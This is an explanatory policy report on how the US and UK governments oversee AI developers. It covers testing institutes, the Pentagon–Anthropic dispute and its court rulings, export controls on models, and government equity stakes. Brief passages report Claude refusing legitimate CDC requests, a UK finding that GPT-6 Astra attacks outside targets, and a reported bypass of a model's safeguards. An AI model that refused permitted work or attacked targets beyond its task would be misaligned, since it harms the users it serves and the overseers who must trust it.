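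The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and recommend a role for the government. It will also review how companies report hacks and other incidents involving AI, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). On 9 October, well before that deadline, the Force said developers must report security incidents with their models.

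The Force changes who is in charge of the government's relations with developers. Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* points out that the administration is not presenting it as a conventional regulator, and its announced tasks do not include testing models. Until 2026, developers' main contact on safety testing was a civilian centre in the Commerce Department. Now the head of the intelligence agencies coordinates all contact with developers, and a developer that dislikes a CAISSI finding can complain to people who see the president. Kratsios and Cairncross are not among the four leaders Trump named, so CAISSI may have to satisfy the Force as well as Commerce and two White House offices.

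The Force's stated task is to keep America ahead in AI, and Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". This puts a tester in a difficult position whenever its results support a delay.

#### More weight or less candour

Some observers told the Associated Press that moving CAISSI closer to the president could give it more prominence and perhaps more money. This is plausible, since a finding that reaches the White House the same day is more likely to get federal systems fixed than one that stays in the Commerce Department. Developers can put off a small technical office, but they will hesitate to refuse a request backed by the president.

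Others fear that politicians will shape the findings. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that the choice of Clayton and Michael turned model safety into a national security matter, to be handled with discretion and secrecy. In his view, this makes consumer protection, privacy and civil rights lower priorities.

Two former officials and one serving official told Reuters that some intelligence analysts now avoid writing assessments that contradict the White House, for fear of retaliation. The Straits Times' *‘Little lily pads’* carries the report, which does not specify the subjects they avoid. Testers at CAISI do different work, but they have seen one director lose his job over his connections and might be equally careful.

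By November the benefits had not appeared. CAISSI still had its $10 million budget and an acting director. No one has reported the White House changing a CAISSI finding, but that is weak reassurance while the centre publishes nothing, because outsiders would have no way to notice such a change. Publishing an unfavourable report on a company that the White House likes would be much better evidence of CAISSI's independence than any promise.

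### UK AISI inside its ministry

UK AISI belongs to DSIT, which also seeks investment from developers. A minister who has just announced a developer's investment has an obvious reason to dislike a damaging report on that developer's model. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, also has a political stake in the institute. During a visit to the United Nations in September 2026, he proposed that the institute play a leading part in AI regulation and safety worldwide, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. His support gives the institute political protection, but it also makes good relations with developers and Washington more valuable to British ministers.

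Business Standard calls UK AISI the best-funded government-backed body of its kind in the world. The money pays for original tests, so the institute depends less on what developers offer. But the money comes from the government, and ministers could cut it.

The institute has also hired from the companies it tests. Its early senior recruits included Jade Leung from OpenAI and Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind. People with this experience know where a developer's own tests are weak, and the institute could hardly examine unreleased models without them. But they may share their former colleagues' assumptions or hope to return to a company later. Britain has accepted that risk to get their expertise, while the White House removed Burns over the same kind of connection.

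The institute's publications are the best evidence of how independent it is. On 28 September 2026, it published its unfavourable results for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI was already selling, even though it had strong reasons to keep OpenAI and the White House happy. Four days earlier, news had broken that Washington wanted British testers to wait for new models.

The institute has also been frank with Parliament. In a letter to a parliamentary committee that month, its director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it had no access to Anthropic's newest model, Claude Mythos 5.1. This was embarrassing for the government, which presents its access to frontier models as a national strength.

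This record shows more independence from developers than from ministers. A report that Astra attacks outside targets is bad for OpenAI, but it also helps a British government that wants to lead on AI safety. A harder test would be a finding that embarrassed the government, such as a serious fault in an AI assistant that a ministry had staked its reputation on.

### Washington asks to go first

The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from Cairncross's office. Politico broke the story on 24 September 2026, citing a person familiar with the matter and a senior US official, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. A British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

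The senior official said the White House wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes the official as saying "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release that same month, so either American testers had already seen Astra or the policy was newer than the official suggested.

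Anthropic appeared to comply. It did not give Mythos 5.1 to UK AISI, and it announced the model as available only to a set of American organisations. It added that it was working with the US government to extend access to more domestic and international partners as soon as possible, according to enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek account of Politico's story. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, so it is not certain that the request caused its decision. De Zoete's letter shows only that the institute lacked access before the request became public.

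OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. It had already supplied GPT-6 Astra, and none of the reports identifies a later model that it withheld. The British government played down the effect and said UK AISI was still working closely with the US government and both companies.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. UK AISI would again get early access to models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to Kommersant's summary of the Telegraph report, *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026). LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reported that the reversal followed lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses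 course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

The evidence for the reversal therefore comes mainly from one newspaper's reporting. UK AISI later tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, which fits that account. It is unclear whether Anthropic ever gave the institute Mythos 5.1.

#### One developer, two governments

The White House had a defensible reason to see the model first. If a model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, the government that sees it first can repair its own systems before anyone else learns of the flaws. But British hospitals and banks use much of the same software, and they stay unprepared for longer when British testers have to wait. The delay also makes joint testing by the two institutes harder.

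Testing in sequence also has a practical drawback, because the longer the first tester takes, the less time the second may have. Under the American request, an agency with one-eighth the funding of the better-equipped institute would have gone first, and the institute would have had whatever time was left.

The case also shows that one government can have more influence over a developer than another. The White House made a request, and nobody cited a law that obliged either company to agree. But the US government had blocked Anthropic's most advanced models for nearly three weeks that June, so the company knew what could happen if it displeased the government. Britain could offer expertise, a market and goodwill. A developer in this position can let the stronger government decide when the other gets to see a model, even if it sincerely wants to work with both.

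UK AISI could not have prevented its loss of access with more money, better staff or a statute guaranteeing its freedom from ministers, because no British law can make the White House let a model leave the United States. A British minister's lobbying in Washington reportedly restored the access. The institute thus depended on its own government's diplomacy to continue testing American companies' models, which gives ministers influence over it outside its formal structure.

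## What happens when a developer refuses a government's terms?

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for every lawful purpose. President Trump responded by ordering all federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk under two laws. A court in California has since struck down most of these measures. An appeals court in Washington upheld one, which lets the Pentagon exclude Anthropic from its contracts and from the work other companies do for the Pentagon.

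### The contract and its two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for Top Secret projects, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

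Anthropic gave the Pentagon looser terms than it gave its ordinary customers. The military could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. But the terms always prohibited using it for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare (roughly, the use of weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision).

Both restrictions were only promises in a contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, so it might never have found out if the Pentagon had broken its promises. It also had no technical means of stopping a forbidden use. Claude Gov included a monitor that scored requests for risk, but Anthropic had no access to the scores and the monitor could not block anything.

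A model can also refuse a task because of its training, even if the contract permits the task. In 2025, for example, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The incident later became important in court.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

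Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave different reasons for objecting to surveillance and to autonomous weapons. He argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to stay within the law would not protect Americans much. He objected to autonomous weapons because Claude was not reliable enough for them. Better models could remove that objection, but the surveillance objection would last until Congress changed the law. Amodei also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

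### The ultimatum and the February orders

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. Amodei published a long essay that month calling for firm limits on using AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the press began to cover the negotiations.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the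 second that it was essential to it.

On 26 February Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with six months for departments such as the Pentagon to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth ordered the designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic", which, read literally, would have barred a firm that sells boots to the army from using Claude to write its advertisements.

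Three days after the posts, Mortlock, Mosman and Levine (2026), in *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”*, noted that neither cited any legal authority. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, wrote the Pentagon's justification after the posts, in a four-page memo dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next day Michael emailed Amodei about new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

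### What contractors did

Many agencies obeyed within hours. The State Department told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic, and the Treasury removed Anthropic's models within a week. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency issued stop-work orders.

Private companies had a harder decision, because they did not know how much of Hegseth's order the Pentagon would enforce. One Anthropic partner moved a project for the Food and Drug Administration, which has nothing to do with defence, to a rival's model. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about being associated with it. Trade associations told the court that their members had seen contracts end and partnerships freeze.

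According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the government's lawyers later described a much narrower ban, telling Judge Lin that the orders would not stop contractors from using Claude for work outside the Pentagon. A contractor could also use it under a general licence to write software for a national security system, unless the Pentagon separately said otherwise. But by then companies had begun to cut ties with Anthropic.

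Anthropic estimated that the full measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, but they were not fully in force long enough to test that estimate. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue grew in the spring. Judge Lin gave this little weight because her injunction had suspended the measures by then.

### Why two courts disagreed

The Pentagon based its designation on two statutes, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). One, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from work on national security systems. The other, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). Companies have 60 days to challenge a FASCSA order, and they do so directly in the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit), according to *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*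 (Hickey, 2026). Anthropic therefore had to bring two cases, and it filed both on 9 March.

| | Section 3252 | FASCSA (Section 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage or subvert a national security system | Sabotage, add unwanted functions, extract data or otherwise manipulate the technology |
| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
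| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful by 2 votes to 1, 25 September |

#### California

Judge Lin suspended the February orders and the Section 3252 designation with a preliminary injunction on 26 March. On 27 August she gave Anthropic summary judgment, a final ruling without a trial, on most of its claims.

On free speech, Judge Lin had to decide whether Anthropic's public statements were a substantial motive for the measures, and whether the government would have taken them anyway. Michael's memo listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the company's risk level had risen. Hegseth and Trump had attacked its rhetoric and politics in the orders themselves. The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused in private. Judge Lin wrote that national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against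 government critics". She was not persuaded by the government's reply because the Pentagon had worked under the same restrictions for two years without recording any supply chain concern.

She also ruled that the government had violated due process by giving Anthropic no chance to respond beforehand. Anthropic could have corrected a basic technical mistake in Michael's memo, where he warned that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic cannot access a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. To replace it, the company has to train a new model, which the Pentagon tests before using. The government's lawyers eventually dropped the claim about interference during operations and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version.

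On administrative law, Judge Lin concluded that Congress had aimed Section 3252 at covert sabotage, and that an open argument about contract terms did not qualify. The Pentagon had also broken its own rules, which require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. The assessment came instead from Michael, who was negotiating with the company he was assessing. Hegseth declared that no milder measure was available, but Lin found no sign that anyone had considered one.

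Anthropic won only in part. Judge Lin rejected its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the Pentagon free to drop Claude and choose another supplier.

#### Washington

The D.C. Circuit was more cautious about intervening from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the FASCSA order while it heard the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military procurement during a war. But they acknowledged that the case raised "novel and difficult questions", as quoted in NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

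In the September opinion, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). In their view, FASCSA does not require a supplier to intend harm. They found it enough that Claude might fail to do something the military needed, whether or not Anthropic could access the model after delivery.

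The majority relied on the refusals at the CDC and on a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed the use of Claude in a military operation. The two courts described that dispute differently. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) summarises the majority's account, in which Anthropic had said that a potential operation would violate its terms. In Judge Lin's account, an unnamed executive had questioned Claude's use while talking to a software vendor, and Amodei then told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection.

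Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read FASCSA as requiring the same malicious intent as Section 3252, and so would have ruled for Anthropic. The majority accepted that the Pentagon had not shown malice on Anthropic's part, so it disagreed with her about what FASCSA requires, not about Anthropic's good faith.

The D.C. Circuit did not reject Judge Lin's reading of Section 3252 either. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* attributes the different results to the words "adversary" and "any person". The wording explains the disagreement about supply chain risk, but the courts also disagreed about why the government acted. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had responded to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, while Judge Lin found that it had punished the company's speech. The D.C. Circuit majority treated the Pentagon's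 failure to follow FASCSA's notice requirements as harmless error.

Michael's memo gives some support to both views of the motive, because it mentions both the contract terms and the press. Judge Lin also relied on timing, since the orders came a day after Amodei's public statement. The timing is weaker evidence than it seems, because Hegseth had set the deadline before the statement, and the statement was itself Anthropic's refusal. The language and scope of the February orders are much harder to explain as a dispute over a clause. The Pentagon did not need to cut Anthropic off from housing regulators or from every company that sells to the military to solve a problem with its own contract.

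### What the government can still forbid

| Measure | What it ordered | Position after the rulings |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order, 27 February | All federal agencies must stop using Anthropic's products | Judge Lin's injunction stops agencies from carrying it out |
| Hegseth's order, 27 February | Military contractors may do no business of any kind with Anthropic | Unlawful. The government conceded that no statute allowed it |
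| Section 3252 designation, 3 March | Exclusion from work on national security systems | Unlawful, and under a permanent injunction |
| FASCSA order, 3 March | Exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain | In force |

The Pentagon can therefore refuse to buy from Anthropic, stop contractors from using it as a subcontractor on Pentagon work, and order them to remove its products from that work. It asked some contractors earlier in 2026 to certify that they were not using Claude, and it set itself a deadline of 30 September to end all activities involving Anthropic. But according to Mondaq, the FASCSA order requires a contractor to remove the products or certify anything only when a Pentagon contracting officer tells it to in writing.

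Contractors may still use Claude for business unrelated to the Pentagon, and civilian agencies may buy it. Some companies will avoid it anyway, because those serving both military and civilian customers may find it easier to use one supplier for everything. As Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) put it, the government "only had to win once" to create risks for everyone involved.

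Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. In California, the government had appealed the March injunction, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

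### Should a supplier be able to limit military operations?

The Pentagon's best argument is that a developer has no democratic authority to make public decisions, such as what counts as mass surveillance. Voters can remove a president who misuses surveillance or weapons, but not Amodei. The D.C. Circuit's majority agreed that the president and the defence secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks".

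Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either restriction. Anthropic may have meant to offer flexibility, but a commander would have good reason to object to phoning a supplier during an operation.

This is a strong reason for the Pentagon not to sign Anthropic's terms. But it does not show that the restrictions took anything away from an elected government, because the Trump administration accepted them when it signed the $200 million agreement with both in force. A buyer that changes its mind can go to another supplier, and Hegseth said he had many.

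The Pentagon's worry about refusals is more serious than its claim of sabotage. A model can decline an urgent request even if its developer means well, and someone could die as a result. But whether Claude refuses depends on its training, not on the contract clauses. The CDC incident also involved a commercial model rather than Claude Gov, so it is weak evidence of how the military's version would behave. Testing is the obvious way to find out, and the Pentagon already did that before each deployment.

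The government's dealings with Anthropic after the designation also make it harder to believe that officials considered the company dangerous. On 7 April, after briefing senior officials from several agencies, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which used its new Mythos model for cyber defence. Ten days later Amodei met White House officials to discuss working together on Mythos. According to news reports cited in Judge Lin's order, NASA and the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, were starting to use the model. Anthropic also renegotiated its testing agreement with CAISI that spring.

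Judge Lin took this as evidence that officials did not really fear a saboteur. The government could answer that a refusal in combat can get people killed, whereas one during a search for software flaws causes delay. That would justify keeping Claude out of weapons systems, but not Trump's order that civilian agencies also stop using it.

### Choosing another supplier or punishing the old one

Anthropic's best argument is that a supplier must be able to refuse a term and publicly explain why without risking its other business. Otherwise any company with government customers, or with customers who have government customers, would have to accept whatever the state demanded. Officials would also hear less from the engineers who know where the technology fails.

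The First Amendment limits the government's power to punish speech, but it doesn't give anyone a right to sell to the Pentagon on their own terms. Anthropic won in California because Judge Lin found that the government had acted because of the company's speech. A developer that quietly refused the same terms would not have had that claim, and it could still face exclusion under the D.C. Circuit's reading of FASCSA. This gives developers a legal reason to make disputes public, even though Michael treated publicity as a sign of hostility in his memo.

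Anthropic's position also has a democratic weakness. Only a few companies make frontier models, and if all of them insisted on the same limits, they would effectively set military policy. Congress is responsible for updating the surveillance law that Amodei says is out of date. A contract clause could temporarily make up for the outdated law, but only for the customers who signed it.

The measures against Anthropic range from choosing a supplier to punishing one. The Pentagon acts as a buyer when it ends its own contracts, and even Judge Lin left it free to do so. The ban on unrelated business with military contractors was punishment, because it did not affect what the Pentagon used. Most of the ban on civilian agencies using Claude was also punishment, because their use had no bearing on combat.

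The FASCSA order is a harder case. Claude can enter military systems inside a contractor's product, so the Pentagon cannot keep it out just by not buying it directly. But ordinary procurement rules already restrict subcontracts with barred suppliers, and they normally give a company notice and a chance to respond before it is barred. Judge Lin noted that Michael never explained in his memo why those rules were inadequate. The D.C. Circuit, however, found that the Pentagon had shown that no less restrictive alternative was available.

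The order covers only the Pentagon's own supply chain, so what it forbids is close to a purchasing decision. But the Pentagon imposed it without the usual notice and under a label that companies associate with foreign spies, which makes it more like a penalty. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government may now use the law against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) similarly complains about uncertainty for contractors. CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, so it has an interest in a narrow reading. But the majority's reasoning does not depend on anything unique to Anthropic, so any developer that trains a model to refuse some requests could create the same risk.

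### What rival developers accepted

Hegseth's January memo applied to every AI contract, so OpenAI, Google and xAI faced the same demand as Anthropic. Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer". In an internal memo that The Information published, Amodei dismissed this as "safety theater" and called much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon had said about it lies. He was writing about a competitor that had just replaced his company, so his description needs independent support.

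Whether a safeguard is contractual or technical matters as much as its wording. Anthropic's restrictions were contractual, so they could not block the Pentagon's actions in the moment. A technical safeguard can block a request without anyone's agreement, which might give a developer more control over an operation than the clauses that Hegseth called a veto. That depends on who runs the safeguard and who can switch it off. Judge Lin did not examine the rival developers' contracts. She mentioned only the reported safety layer and Hegseth's remark that no other supplier had raised Anthropic's concerns.

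A group of OpenAI and Google staff, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief in Washington supporting Anthropic. In California, 38 people who worked at major AI companies warned that the government's measures would discourage professionals from debating the risks of their own technology. Their employers had a commercial reason to stay out of the argument because, according to Mondaq, Anthropic's rivals were by then offering their models for defence and classified work.

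Competition also limits what one developer can achieve by refusing. Anthropic could prevent Claude's use under terms it rejected, but it could not stop the Pentagon from buying another model for the same purpose. Its two restrictions would constrain the military only if other capable suppliers insisted on them too, or if Congress wrote them into law.

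## How much power do contracts, permits and emergency laws give a state over a developer?

A state has most power over a developer when it controls something the company needs and cannot get elsewhere. Permission to sell a model is that important to the largest developers, while few government contracts are. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department took two of Anthropic's models off the market with a single letter.

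The organisational theorists Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik argued in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978) that an organisation has to respond to whoever controls the resources it needs, such as money, materials or legal permission. In their resource dependence theory, the controller's power over the organisation depends on how important the resource is, how freely the controller can withhold it, and whether anyone else can supply it.

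A resource can be important because it makes up a large share of an organisation's income or costs. It can also be critical, meaning that the organisation could not keep working without it. Electricity is a small part of most offices' spending, but few could open without it.

Dependence can run in both directions. The Pentagon also depended on Claude, but having other suppliers made it easier for Hegseth to threaten Anthropic.

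### What the Pentagon contract was worth

Anthropic put its revenue run rate at $14 billion in February 2026. A run rate scales recent sales up to a full year, so it is not what the company actually earned in any year. Even if all $200 million of the two-year Pentagon agreement had fallen in one year, its share would have been:

$200 million ÷ $14,000 million ≈ 1.4%

Spread evenly over the two years, the contract would have been about 0.7% of revenue, which a company can survive losing. For a start-up with $400 million in annual revenue, the same contract paid in a single year would be half its revenue.

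The Pentagon contract's share of Anthropic's revenue understates the possible loss, because Hegseth's order could also drive away customers who work for the Pentagon. If, to take invented figures, those customers provided 20% of Anthropic's revenue, or $2.8 billion, and half of that business left, Anthropic would lose $1.4 billion from them and $200 million from the Pentagon. The total of $1.6 billion is 11.4% of revenue and eight times the value of the contract. Anthropic's own estimate of the damage from the full measures was higher, at several billion dollars.

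The California ruling has since reduced this exposure. But a developer deciding whether to refuse a contract term can't know what a court will strike down, or how many customers will leave before the court rules.

### Export licences, for chips and then for models

The Commerce Department decides which American products and technology need an export licence, mainly under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It can write a public rule or send one company a private "is informed" letter that imposes a licence requirement immediately. Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security.

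Chip export licences affect most developers indirectly, because chipmakers usually need them rather than developers. A developer that wants a data centre abroad also depends on these licences. OpenAI, for example, is a partner in Stargate UAE, a complex in Abu Dhabi that needs American chips. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in exchange for licences.

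On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to restrict access to an AI model for the first time (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Its letter barred foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for public use. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone.

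The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, by then the former White House AI czar, claimed that a trusted partner had found a way past Fable's safeguards and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the evidence as a narrow bypass that revealed a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find.

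Commerce's legal case had gaps. The department relied on a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but its order covered every foreign national. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also questions whether using a model counts as exporting it. For foreigners inside the United States, the rules cover the "release" of technology, which normally means handing over something like source code. A customer who asks Claude a question receives an answer, not the model's weights. Commerce could reply that a rival can train its own model on enough of those answers, which is called distillation. But under the department's earlier guidance, merely potential access to a technology is not a release.

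A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. Commerce's export decisions are hard to challenge in court because the 2018 Act exempts them from the law under which courts usually review federal agencies. Lawsuits are also slow, and Anthropic's best products were off the market, so it negotiated instead.

Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. According to Lutnick's letter, quoted in Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and releases for Mythos, Fable and "future models". Lutnick gave no end date for the promise about future models.

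That same month the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. OpenAI agreed but objected to this becoming "the long-term default" (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). The order against Anthropic had shown what the government could do to a company that refused. Fear may not have been OpenAI's only reason for agreeing, since Altman called extensive safety testing "not a bad idea" while criticising the government for picking customers.

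The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, because officials can track chips by serial number but cannot track software that way. This is a good objection to controlling models that people have already downloaded. But when a model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer is a chokepoint, and the June order took effect within hours.

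Anthropic wanted Congress to write the government's power to block a dangerous model into law, with a transparent process based on technical facts. It did not object to the power itself. In Pfeffer and Salancik's terms, such a law would leave permission to sell just as critical but give officials less discretion to withhold it.

### Land, electricity and federal laboratories

No single official controls the electricity a data centre needs to run. Counties and states issue most land-use and air permits, and utilities connect buildings to the grid. In Memphis, for example, the county health department decided whether xAI could run gas turbines at its data centre, and it approved 15 in July 2025.

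A developer that dislikes one state's terms can look for a site in another. It loses much of that bargaining power once it has built a data centre, because it cannot move the building.

The federal government has mostly used land and permits to attract developers. In July 2025, President Trump ordered faster federal permits for data centres. The Energy Department has also chosen four of its own sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee, for AI data centres and power plants. Developers that build on these sites will lease the land from the federal government.

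The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025, lets developers take part in government science. The Energy Department is connecting its national laboratories' supercomputers and research data in a platform for AI-driven research. By the end of that year, 24 organisations had signed collaboration agreements, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Some of the laboratories' data exists nowhere else, so a developer that was excluded could not replace it. But the developer could still sell its models, and exclusion would probably hurt its scientific work and its reputation in Washington more than its income.

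### Government shares in developers

OpenAI has offered to give the US government 5% of the company, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* (Ziady, 2026). Under the proposal, the government would hold the same share of each leading American developer through a fund like Alaska's, which invests the state's oil wealth. At OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, the government's stake in the company would be worth $42.6 billion. The plan might need an act of Congress, and it was unclear whether other developers supported it.

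Pfeffer and Salancik discussed moves like OpenAI's offer of a 5% stake to the US government as co-optation, in which an organisation gives a powerful outsider a place inside it in the hope of winning support. News of the offer broke two days after Commerce lifted its controls on Anthropic, but OpenAI was not simply reacting to those controls. *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure* (Avcioglu, 2026) cites a CNBC report that Altman first pitched the idea to the administration in early 2025.

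The government owns about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, and it holds a "golden share" in US Steel that gives it unusual power over the company's operations. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed giving it a much larger stake in the largest AI companies through a one-time 50% tax, paid in shares. Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026), a libertarian attack on the plan, notes that the government would also get board seats and the power to block decisions.

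A 5% stake without votes would give the government a reason to protect OpenAI's profits, though not the power to give the company orders. If a safety decision cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, the public fund holding the stake would lose about $4.3 billion. In *Government AI is a terrible idea*, former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg warns that a government that both owns and regulates AI companies would make it easier for the biggest ones to shut out smaller ones. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, prefers small, non-voting stakes whose returns go into a separate fund. This would limit political control of the companies, but the state would still lose money whenever it restrained them.

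A government could also require a stake in a developer as a condition of operating in the country. Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) describes a technology podcast whose panellists suggested a stake of 5% to 10% on those terms. The government's power would then come from the threat to withhold permission, which it could use before it owned any shares.

### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act comes closest to letting the president order a developer to supply its product. President Truman signed it in 1950, during the Korean War, and Congress has extended it many times. The extension in force in February 2026 ran through September of that year, so any later use depends on another renewal.

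Title I of the US Defense Production Act lets the president make a company put national defence orders ahead of its other work. Wilfully refusing is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. The Act also lets the government make loans to increase production, enter voluntary agreements with industry, and collect information from companies.

Presidents have defined national defence broadly when using the Defense Production Act. AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) lists its use for Covid supplies, baby formula, California's energy crisis and hurricane relief in Puerto Rico. In *The Defense Production Act*, Grabow (2026) complains that administrations of both parties have turned the law into a general-purpose tool for intervening in the economy.

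The government had previously used the Defense Production Act in AI only to get information. In 2023, President Biden relied on Title VII of the Act to make developers report their training activities and safety tests. Boak (2024), in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*, reported the start of that requirement, which Trump revoked when he returned to office. Hegseth's threat in February 2026 went much further, because he appeared to have Title I's compulsory powers in mind.

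The Volokh Conspiracy's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the Defense Production Act* (2026) presents Rozenshtein's argument that the legality of an order under the Act depends on what the government demands. The government might demand the same Claude model without the two contractual restrictions and describe this as an ordinary order for a product Anthropic already sells. Anthropic could answer that it has never sold Claude on those terms. Under Commerce's rules for priority orders, a company may reject an order if the buyer will not meet the company's regularly established terms of sale, or if the company does not supply the item. It is unclear whether a ban on mass surveillance counts as a term of sale under these rules.

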